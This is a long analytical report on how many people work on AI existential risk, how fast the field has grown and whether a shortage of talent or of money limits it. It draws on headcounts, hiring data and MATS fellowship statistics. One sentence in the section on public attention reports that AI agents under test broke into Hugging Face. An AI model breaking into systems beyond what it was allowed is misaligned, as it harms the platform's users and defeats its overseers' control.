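# The growth of the AI existential-risk workforce and whether a shortage of talent limits AI safety research

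## What the field is and what it means to say it is short of people

AI existential-risk work is paid work whose main aim is to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. It includes technical AI safety research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do. It also includes AI governance work, which is research, policy and advocacy on the laws, institutions and company practices that reduce the risk. The field also employs generalists, who run operations, manage programmes, recruit staff or build up the field, and a small number of grantmakers, who find and evaluate projects for a foundation or donor to fund.

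### Employers, money and ways in

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have their own safety and policy teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Nonprofits include research groups such as Redwood Research, independent evaluators such as METR, which tests companies' models, and campaigning groups such as PauseAI. Governments employ people at the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University researchers work in dedicated centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in individual professors' laboratories. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) also lists startups, including Goodfire, which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

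Companies and governments pay their own staff. Nonprofits rely mostly on philanthropy, and Zurek (2026) estimates in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that well over half of the philanthropic money comes from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That foundation does not fund some broad categories of projects, so its choices largely determine which jobs exist.

Newcomers to research usually start with an introductory course or a university group, then apply for a fellowship, a funded programme of about three months in which they do research under a mentor. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Those who get a first job tend to get it after a fellowship. Governance also has fellowships, but its jobs are often based in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Generalists have few programmes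 of any kind, and Zurek thinks personal connections are their most promising way into the field.

For a long time only a handful of people worked in the field. The oldest organisations on McAleese's list are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2000) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2005). DeepMind followed in 2010, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Growth stayed slow until about 2020 and then picked up sharply. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the fellowship programme MATS all date from 2021, and METR and the British government's institute from 2023. The Oxford institute closed in 2024, and according to McAleese the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from technical research to advocacy the same year. By then AI existential risk was a profession with employers, entry routes and specialisms, and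 in 2025 it had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time workers.

### Four claims in one phrase

The idea that such fields lack people more than money spread through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their careers and donations. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours made the case in a 2015 article, *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Large new funders had entered the movement's priority areas from 2014, and their money created demand for certain skills faster than people could acquire them. By 2018 the organisation had doubts about the term "talent gap". In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, it admitted that it had helped cause confusion and argued that fields lack specific skills rather than talent in general. When an employer needs a narrower set of skills, suitable people are harder to find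 and any given applicant is less likely to qualify.

In its simplest sense, "talent-constrained" means that posts stay empty. Here, a *shortage* means that posts stay unfilled at the pay on offer even though the employer has the money for them. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines an occupational shortage similarly, as a sustained period in which employers want more workers than are willing to work at the prevailing pay and conditions. It adds that every labour market has some vacancies, and that nobody has found the exact line between a tight market and a shortage. Counting vacancies can also understate how hard it is to hire. *How to Define Labour Shortage* (Köllő, Nagy and Tóth) reports that more than 80 percent of Hungarian industrial firms complained of a shortage while their vacancy rate was barely 2 percent. It explains that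 many firms never create a job they expect to be unable to fill.

Others use "shortage" to mean that pay is rising because employers are bidding for the same people. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) lists five senses in which a country might produce too few scientists, such as fewer than before or fewer than its competitors. Only unmet demand that raises pay tends to correct itself, because the higher pay draws people in. Nonprofits, however, have reasons not to raise pay. In an example from 80,000 Hours, with figures added here, ten employees earn $100,000 each and the employer must offer 10 percent more to attract an eleventh. If fairness requires the same raise for everyone, the payroll goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the eleventh person costs $210,000. People who choose a job for its mission also may not respond much to pay.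 A nonprofit can therefore have a real shortage even when its salaries are flat.

A third claim is that one more good hire is worth more than the money the hire costs. The usual evidence is a 2018 survey that asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would make them indifferent to losing a typical recent hire for three years (the exact wording is in 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*). The median answers were several hundred thousand dollars for a junior employee and millions for a senior one. Yet these organisations together had hired only 30 to 50 people in the previous year, and had turned away candidates who looked qualified. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (80,000 Hours, 2018) suggests that leaders were valuing someone they had already found, trained and come to trust,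 whereas a new recruit takes up senior staff time and may not work out. The answers also depend on how useful extra money is to the respondent, since a leader with no good use for another million dollars will name a very large sum even for an ordinary colleague. The survey is therefore decent evidence that experienced staff are hard to replace, but not a reliable guide to the value of the next applicant.

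The broadest claim is that the field would make faster progress with more people in it. This can be true even when every existing post is filled, if nobody has funded other posts that would benefit society. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, called such a gap a "social demand shortage". The economists David Blank and George Stigler had considered the idea in a 1957 study of engineers and rejected it for lack of clear criteria, according to Köllő and colleagues. The same objection applies here, because anyone who thinks that AI could kill everyone will want more people working on the problem at almost any size of field. Knowing that they want more people doesn't settle whether the next million dollars should go to training or to salaries.

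### Money and people at the margin

Take an organisation that has funds for five research posts and finds two acceptable candidates. It makes two hires. With pay and standards fixed, the number of hires is the smaller of two quantities:

hires = min(funded posts, acceptable candidates) = min(5, 2) = 2.

An organisation with funds for five posts and only two acceptable candidates can make two hires. Funding a sixth post would not increase that number, but each additional acceptable candidate would, until all five posts were filled and the organisation needed more money to hire anyone else. If it instead had funds for two posts and five acceptable candidates, it would still make two hires, but it would then need money for three more posts, rather than more candidates, to hire three more people.

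If both organisations exist at once, the field has seven funded posts, seven acceptable candidates and four hires. One employer needs more people to raise its output, while the other needs more money. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Constraints on effective altruism* describes a similar pair, each with ten staff. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable, while the other has under $1 million and cannot afford the suitable people who contact it. Field-wide totals don't show this difference. Nor do they show that, in the first example, the three candidates the poorer employer turns away could fill the richer employer's vacancies without any new money or people, if they have the skills it wants.

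In practice, an employer with spare money can hire some extra people by raising pay, searching for longer or training someone who nearly qualified, though each extra hire costs more. 80,000 Hours points out that an organisation can lack both money and people, as when its programme is easy to expand but needs many expensive staff with a rare skill. Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported that neither money nor hiring was holding them back. Management may be the limit in such cases. For example, an employer with the money and good candidates to fill five posts, but only enough experienced staff to guide two newcomers, will sensibly hire two.

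The dispute therefore has to be about which input would raise output most if the field had a little more of it, given what it already has. That input is the *binding constraint*. Comparing inputs requires a common unit, such as the extra useful work from spending $1 million on training researchers, on attracting supervisors, or on salaries for people who already qualify. All three may add substantial useful work, and funders who notice a difference will shift money towards the best use, which narrows the gap. Anyone who names a single bottleneck for the field should therefore give some evidence that the gap is large.

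Whether there is a shortage also depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable", since the employer with three vacancies could fill them next week by lowering its standards. *Absorption* means turning new people or money into useful work without lowering the work's average quality. A field with plenty of money and applicants can still absorb them slowly.

### How economists test for a shortage

Economists took up the problem in the 1950s, when American employers and officials complained that they could not find enough engineers and scientists. A shortage is puzzling in a free labour market, because pay ought to rise until the posts are filled. Alchian, Arrow and Capron's *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (RAND Corporation, 1958) examined in what sense a shortage could exist. The next year, Arrow and Capron answered that demand can keep rising faster than pay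 and supply adjust. Employers with unfilled posts raise pay gradually. Higher pay brings in more engineers and persuades some employers to manage with fewer. That would close the gap if demand stayed the same, but demand has risen again by the time pay adjusts.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked markets. For a single market it reduces to two lines. Let *X* be the number of unfilled posts and *w* the level of pay. Demand at unchanged pay grows by *e* posts a year, each unit of extra pay closes the gap by *s* posts, and employers raise pay at a speed *k* for each unfilled post:

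d*w*/d*t* = *kX*

d*X*/d*t* = *e* − *skX*

If the market starts in balance, the number of unfilled posts rises and levels off at *e*/(*sk*), while pay ends up rising by *e*/*s* a year. In an invented example, demand grows by 60 posts a year, each extra $1,000 of pay closes the gap by 6 posts, and employers raise pay by $100 a year for each unfilled post. The market then settles at 100 unfilled posts, with pay rising by $10,000 a year. If employers react twice as fast, the number of unfilled posts halves, but pay still rises by $10,000 a year. Once demand stops growing, the shortage fades. Köllő and colleagues note that the speed of reaction depends on institutions and on how many people work under long contracts. Fixed grants and public-sector pay scales would make it slow in AI safety.

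One sign of a shortage of this kind would be that more funded posts are vacant and stay vacant longer. Another would be that pay rises relative to pay for similar work. If safety researchers' salaries only keep pace with those of other machine-learning engineers, the scarce people are machine-learning engineers in general. Barnow and colleagues expect employers facing a shortage to advertise more widely, pay referral bonuses, relax their minimum qualifications, train people themselves, or turn down work.

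A high rejection rate is much weaker evidence of whether the field is short of people. 80,000 Hours estimates that typical hiring rounds accept between 1 and 10 percent of applicants, so an employer that accepted three times the usual share would still reject most of them. Zurek heard that generalist openings attract hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the employer's expectations.

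There is very little good data on vacancies and pay in this field. Zurek found almost nothing public on what governance organisations need, and warns that much of the published material comes from a few sources, chiefly MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Employers' complaints of a shortage need checking against other evidence. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*, describe decades of claims that America was short of scientists and engineers, which figures on pay, employment and enrolment often failed to support. Even when demand does jump, training takes years, so new graduates can arrive after the need has passed. In an example Freeman and Salzman give, oil companies raised starting pay for petroleum engineers early in this century, and by 2015 universities were producing five times as many graduates in the subject as in 2005–06.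 That was more than the industry was hiring, and oil prices were falling.

### From concern to research

Public concern about AI adds to useful research only through a chain of steps. Concerned people must apply for a course, a fellowship or a job. Some applicants must get places and complete the training. Employers must then have the posts, money and supervisors to hire them, and the hires must do research that reduces the risk. Having more people at one step does not guarantee more at the next. If the available mentors can take 100 fellows, doubling the number of applicants still produces 100 fellows, though perhaps better ones. If employers have funds for only 40 of those fellows, more mentors would add trained people but no hires.

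## How many people do this work and how fast the number has grown

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), the most complete count of the field, estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance work. (Two half-time researchers make one full-time equivalent.) McAleese had estimated 400 in 2022, of whom 300 were technical. On these figures, the field almost tripled in three years, but not all of the increase comes from hiring, because the later count covers more kinds of work. Both totals also add up guesses about dozens of organisations.

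### Counting organisation by organisation

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. McAleese then checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent research, and made what *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* calls an intuitive guess of how many people worked there. Many policy institutes also work on other subjects, so McAleese had to guess what share of their staff worked on AI safety.

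McAleese's first version listed 620 staff at 70 technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones. Apart Research, which organises research hackathons, appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. After a reader noticed, McAleese replaced the two entries with one of 30 people. The corrected version lists 604 technical staff, and 500 staff at 49 non-technical organisations.

More than half of the technical groups have five people or fewer. Six employers account for about a third of the technical total: the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire (29). About 120 people work at organisations that McAleese classes under interpretability, and 100 at organisations that test models. Only 8 work at groups devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, which was once a large part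 of the field. These subject totals are rough because McAleese gives each organisation one label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers.

Governments employ about one in eight of the people on the two lists. McAleese counts 75 people at the British institute (technical and governance staff combined), 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of the three existed before 2023, so their 135 people account for about a fifth of the field's apparent growth since 2022. These too are estimates from public information, not official staff figures.

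Estimates of the number of technical researchers in 2022 ranged from about 100 to 300. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that year that there were about ten technical groups with about ten researchers each, up from about 30 people in 2017. Others estimated 150 or 200, and McAleese estimated 300.

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, tried to combine the evidence for 80,000 Hours and arrived at about 400 people, with a 90% chance that the true number lay between 200 and 1,000. Hilton made three estimates:

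- A public database of people and organisations, AI Watch, suggested 196 technical and 151 governance staff.
- An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, which Hilton adapted and which allowed for relevant work in university departments, gave 580 and 100.
- McAleese's 2022 list, with small changes to the categories, gave 267 and 81.

Hilton then took the geometric mean (the cube root of the three figures multiplied together), which a single high figure raises less than it would an ordinary average. The result for technical research was about 310. McAleese's list was one of the three inputs, so the agreement with McAleese's total of 400 is weaker support than it would be if the two estimates were independent. The technical figure that allowed for university work was also three times the one from the database, so the estimate depends heavily on how many academics should be counted.

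Hilton's 400 replaced an earlier 80,000 Hours figure of 300. The increase came from a better estimate, not from 100 new hires. Hilton also tried to count people in supporting roles, such as operations, and got about 800, but the 90% range ran from 2 to 2,357, so the number was effectively unknown. The number of support staff matters for comparisons over time, because McAleese's 2022 count was of researchers, broadly defined, while the 2025 lists include campaign groups and fellowship programmes such as MATS, which accounts for 20 people on the technical list.

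### Who is missing and who may not belong

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted only people who work at AI safety organisations. Many academics do relevant research without calling it AI safety or belonging to such an organisation, and the technical list included few Chinese groups. The same researcher put the center's technical staff at 18, not the 10 McAleese had listed. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. McAleese accepted the general point. The total leaves out, for example, a university researcher who spends half the week on new alignment methods and half on ordinary model testing, although two such people do as much safety research as one full-time employee.

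80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide for people choosing careers, also treats 1,100 as a likely undercount, for the same reason. It estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks, including some who focus on risks other than AI systems seeking power, but gives no breakdown. The larger figure is believable for this wider field, but it doesn't correct McAleese's count, which used a narrower definition. Even a few thousand people would be a small workforce compared with those of other causes. The guide notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

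On the governance side, the mistakes tend to go the other way, toward overcounting. McAleese listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Someone who works there replied that the centre covers a broad range of AI ethics and humanities research, and that perhaps a quarter of it bears on the risks of very advanced AI, which would make about 6 people. McAleese's 2022 estimate for the centre was 4, so most of the apparent sixfold growth probably comes from a looser definition.

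The same person expected similar trouble with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 people on the list. If a quarter is also the right share for Ada Lovelace, the AI Now Institute (15) and the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington (20), the count for the four institutes together would fall from 75 people to about 19, and the non-technical total from 500 to under 450. The published table also omits Anthropic's governance staff, though it lists ten each for OpenAI and DeepMind.

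The total of 1,100 is more reliable than the near-even split between technical and governance work, because the technical number is probably too low and the governance number may be too high.

### Safety staff at the largest companies

The frontier companies do not publish the size of their safety teams, and they declined to give figures to Parmy Olson for her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which Mint republished. She asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count the staff from outside. In March 2026 it estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

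McAleese's technical list does not include xAI and has only 85 people at the other three companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai counted 119 people at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's 40.

Most of the gap exists because McAleese and Glass.ai counted different groups of people. McAleese looked at the companies' safety research agendas and published work, and tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for anyone whose job was to make AI safe or trustworthy. According to Mint, this included people who keep the systems secure and people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also included "fellows" on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Much of this work is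 useful, but many of these people work on harms far less severe than human extinction.

Hiring in the six months between the two counts explains less of the difference. Anthropic's total headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and 30 September 2026, according to a stock-market filing described by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Fivefold growth in 21 months is about 8% a month. If the safety teams had grown at that pace, McAleese's count of 40 people would have risen to about 63 by March 2026, far short of 119.

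OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide better ones. Anthropic gave the most specific answer, saying that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people spend their working day reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond.

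The companies' criticism of the method is fair, because many of their researchers have the job title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show what they do. Glass.ai tried to include these people but could only use what they had posted publicly, and Olson concedes that the analysis probably missed some relevant staff. The companies could settle the matter by publishing a number and a definition, but they have chosen not to. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the total for the whole field from about 1,100 to about 1,400, though the added people would include many who work on security and everyday harms.

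### How fast the field has grown

The average yearly growth rate between two counts depends only on the first number, the last number and the years between them:

growth per year = (last count ÷ first count)^(1/years) − 1

McAleese's count of technical staff rose from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year. The count for the whole field rose from 400 to 1,100 over the same period, or 40% a year. Yet *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports annual growth of 21% in technical staff and 24% in the number of technical organisations.

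McAleese got those lower rates by fitting a curve to every year from 2010 to 2025. The list doesn't include past staff numbers, so the model gives every organisation its present size from the day it started. In the model, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers every year from 2010 to 2025, and Anthropic has 40 from 2021 onwards. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people did this kind of research then. The model has more than 50 for that year, over half of them at DeepMind, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

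This assumption removes all growth inside organisations, so the technical total can rise only when a new group starts. The organisations on the corrected list that existed by 2022 have 386 people in total at their present sizes, including those in three groups that later closed. Growth from 386 to 604 is 16% a year, well below the 26% from the two separate counts.

McAleese suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and grew linearly to its present size. Under that assumption, Anthropic would have had about 11 safety researchers in 2022 instead of 40, and a group that started that year would have had one. The list then gives only about 158 people in 2022 and growth of 56% a year. That rate is surely too high, since McAleese found about 300 people at the time and some groups hire most of their staff in the first year or two. But the list alone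 can't rule out either extreme.

| Comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: separate counts | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical: 2025 list, present sizes throughout | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Technical: 2025 list, each group growing from one person | 158 | 604 | 56% |
| Non-technical: separate counts | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Non-technical: 2025 list, present sizes throughout | 294 | 489 | 18% |
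| Whole field: separate counts | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Whole field: 2025 lists, present sizes throughout | 680 | 1,093 | 17% |

The separate counts have the advantage that the 2022 one was made at the time, but a second search finds groups the first one missed. McAleese's new list includes more than 100 technical staff for 2016, while the old one included fewer than 50. One reader inferred from the steady upward revisions that the current total is also too low, perhaps by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that the old model assumed organisations grew gradually, so the new one gives higher figures for early years even where the organisations are the same. The revisions are therefore weak evidence of how many people are missing from the current total.

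A reasonable guess for technical research is growth of around 25% a year since 2022, which lies between the results of the two extreme assumptions and is close to the rate from the separate counts. The governance figures don't support such a definite estimate. An increase from 100 to 500 would mean growth of 71% a year, but organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in the published table, and some of those people, like the Leverhulme staff, are included because the definition loosened. McAleese gives a rate of about 30% a year, but the model behind it adds the same number of people each year, so it has no constant percentage rate.

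Google Scholar profiles also offer evidence that governance work has grown. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, which is faster growth than any in the table. But anyone can add the label to a profile, and it covers people who study privacy or copyright as well as those who worry about extinction.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. If the field kept growing by 17% to 40% a year after September 2025, it would have between 1,300 and 1,700 full-time equivalents at the end of 2026, counted by McAleese's method. The upper end of this extrapolation assumes that the rapid expansion of governance work after 2022 was real and has continued.

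### Growth beside that of the AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models have grown faster than the field that studies their risks. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared its figure of 21% annual growth for the safety field with perhaps 30 to 40% for capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. The reader noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 four years later, and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. Those increases are equivalent to about 78% a year for OpenAI and 41% a year for papers.

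The companies have grown faster since then. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times story relayed by The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. The planned increase of 3,500 people is about three times McAleese's count of the whole field. Anthropic's fivefold growth is about 150% a year. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the latest twelve months, which implies somewhat more than 5,000 employees.

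These totals overstate the growth of capabilities research because they include all employees, even sales staff and lawyers. OpenAI, for instance, planned to hire mostly for product development, engineering, research and sales. It would be better to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of people who develop new models, but the companies publish neither. Benjamin Todd put the number of capabilities researchers worldwide at more than 100,000 in 2022. McAleese thought the true figure was far lower because only people who advance the state of the art should count.

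The number of machine-learning papers grew 41% a year, about the same as the 40% that McAleese's two counts give for AI existential-risk work as a whole and well above the 26% they give for technical safety research. On the more cautious estimates in the table, both parts of the field grew more slowly than machine-learning research. Safety teams inside the companies may have grown as fast as the rest of the staff or faster, but there is no earlier count by the same method to compare with Glass.ai's 3.4%.

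## Whether growing concern about AI has brought people into the field

Growing concern about AI has probably brought in many of the people who now apply for courses, fellowships and jobs. It is harder to show that this concern enlarged the workforce, because technical organisations were already multiplying before ChatGPT, and funding for training, advertising and salaries grew over the same years. Jobs have also grown much more slowly than applications.

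### When attention rose and what followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes humanity within a few years, came out in April 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow AI development.

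If these events brought people into the field, applications should have risen faster after them. 80,000 Hours (2025) gives yearly figures for clicks on its job board and applications for its career-advice calls. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives the number of people who took its free online courses, where many newcomers start. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts completed applications to MATS, the largest research fellowship.

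The 2022 figure for MATS, about 94 applicants, is an estimate. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports 31 fellows, and a MATS leader gave the acceptance rate as 33% in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The founding dates of organisations come from the lists in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, with Apart Research counted once.

| Year | Job-board clicks | Advice applications | Course participants | MATS applications (summer) | Technical groups founded | Governance groups founded |
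|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 146,532 | 909 | – | – | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 221,906 | 2,193 | – | – | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 431,602 | 5,663 | 400 | about 94 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 781,381 | 7,949 | 900 | – | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 961,519 | 9,444 | 3,500 | 1,184 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 1,454 | 5 (to September) | 2 (to September) |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 2,210 | – | – |

80,000 Hours' job board and advice service grew fastest in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only a month before that year ended. Clicks on the job board rose 94% in 2022, 81% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. Applications for advice rose 158%, 40% and 19% in the same years. Spending by 80,000 Hours probably contributed more to the 2022 jump than ChatGPT did, since it nearly doubled that year, from $3.4 million to $6.7 million.

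Advertising also explains part of the later growth. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships from 2023 to mid-2025, then cut back because they were not attracting enough promising people for the money. Website visits fell in the second half of 2025, and the organisation's *Half-year update* attributes this mainly to the cut. Public attention to AI risk was high in those months. The organisation's video about "AI 2027" had nearly two million views in its first week in July, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared in September. Any concern they created did not bring in enough website visits to make up for the lost advertising.

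Clicks on 80,000 Hours' job board are an imperfect measure of interest in AI, because the board also lists work on other problems, such as global health and animal welfare. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) reports that about 88% of users since early 2025 had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI. The board began featuring those jobs more prominently in the same period, so the percentage partly reflects what users saw first.

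The number of BlueDot participants more than doubled in 2023 and almost quadrupled in 2024. The larger increase came when BlueDot had more money. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact general support 2024* (2024) records a grant of about $5 million over two years, and BlueDot raised another $25 million in 2025. Because the courses are free, the number of participants depends on both how many people want to join and how many groups BlueDot can afford to run.

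By 2026, more than 10,000 people had studied with BlueDot Impact. That total includes people who studied biosecurity, and fewer will have finished a course on AI. BlueDot's *Who we are*, written while the organisation was still based in London, gives a figure of just over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022.

Applications to MATS are better evidence that concern mattered. Summer applications rose about twelvefold between 2022 and 2024, and ChatGPT and the open statements were released between those two rounds. MATS advertised more widely for summer 2023, with a Twitter post and a mention on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, but while that round was still open it had not seen a large influx from those sources. However, 2022 was the first round open to everyone, and a new programme can grow quickly just because people hear of it.

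Growth in applications then sped up again after "AI 2027". Applications for the summer programme rose 23% between 2024 and 2025, and 52% between 2025 and 2026. Those for the winter programme rose 48%, from 878 to 1,296, between early 2025 and early 2026. But MATS had begun paid marketing by then. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, mentioned sponsoring NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and several podcasts, including The Cognitive Revolution, in that podcast's January 2026 interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* also notes that some applicants had applied before, so part of the increase consists of repeat applicants. The round for summer 2026 closed on 18 January, before the events of that July could affect it.

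The dates when organisations started fit less well with the idea that public concern brought people into the field. Twenty-three technical groups started in 2021 and 2022, and 25 in 2023 and 2024. The big increase came before ChatGPT. The list probably undercounts the earlier years, since a small group that started in 2021 and soon closed would be easy to miss in 2025. But the number of new governance organisations did rise after ChatGPT, from 6 in 2021 and 2022 to 18 in the next two years.

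### The intake of 2026

More than 20 research fellowships now operate, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts their expected 2026 output at 2,000 to 2,500 fellows. Governance has roughly 15 to 20 fellowships, and Zurek guesses that their yearly output is in the mid-hundreds. Although acceptance rates are often below 3%, some programmes leave places empty, perhaps because too few applicants meet their standards. MATS planned about 120 fellows per cohort and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

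MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 applicants through the selection, after removing seven duplicate records:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
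| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screen, which removed only people who clearly fell short. Language models also scored the remaining applications. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems and attracted about three-quarters of all applicants, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Half of the technical score came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS left the research-skills score unchanged if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' subjects, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.

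Suppose an applicant scores 80 for research, 63 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills (invented scores, out of 100). The total is 72.6 if their experience is directly relevant, but 56.6 if it is in a distant field. Applicants describe their motivation in the first stage, but the formula gives it no weight. So however worried they are, people who leave another science because of the news start well behind people who already work on language models.

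About 60% of those who passed the first screen did not advance past scoring. Mentors then ranked fewer than a quarter of the 804 people they could consider. Offer rates also varied by track. Of the 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, 107 (6.4%) received offers, compared with 17 of 445 (3.8%) for the policy and strategy track. People could apply to several tracks, so these groups overlap.

MATS has become much harder to get into since 2022. Summer applications have grown about 23-fold, while places have grown about fourfold. The programme accepted one applicant in three in 2022. For summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of those who filled in the first form, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

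### What becomes of the fellows

Most MATS fellows stay in the field. Kidd, writing for MATS during its fundraising for 2026, reported that 80% of those who took part before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% had founded organisations or teams. By August 2026 the programme had 631 alumni, and MATS reported that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 worked in AI safety or security. The later figure includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find work, so the drop from 80% to 75% does not prove that the job market has worsened.

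Neither figure is exactly the share of fellows that employers hired. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd first described the 80% as having permanent jobs, then explained that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. Those researchers are not evidence that employers had jobs to fill.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. A few months later, it had 446 alumni. MATS warns that the survey was voluntary and that successful alumni were much more likely to answer, so the results should be treated as an upper bound on the program's effect.

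The other fellowships may place a smaller share of their fellows in the field than MATS does, because MATS is unusually prestigious and employers know its mentors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions Chris Clay's summary of several technical and governance programmes, which also gives a figure of about 80%, but Clay gave several reasons to distrust it. Zurek doubts that the true share across all the advanced fellowships is much above 80% and thinks it could well be lower, especially for short or remote ones. Applying MATS's 80% to all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows of 2026 would predict 1,600 to 2,000 new workers in one year, more than McAleese's count of the whole field in 2025.

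Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it does not show how much MATS helped, because the programme admits about one applicant in 18 and picks people who might have found AI safety jobs without it. According to Kidd, about 15% of fellows already have doctorates, and those who arrive with research experience do much better on average. A fairer test would compare the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026 with the 63 whom mentors ranked but MATS waitlisted. If most of the 63 are also working in AI safety in two years, the fellowship will have mattered less than its placement rate suggests.

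### Other causes of the growth

Philanthropic donors paid for much of the training in AI safety. MATS described itself as well funded by Coefficient Giving, which under its earlier name also supported BlueDot. BlueDot has raised $71 million in all. Concern about AI motivates these donors too, but they are a few people who were worried long before ChatGPT. Public concern can lead more people to apply for fellowships, but without new money to pay stipends, the growth in applications at MATS would mostly have produced more rejections.

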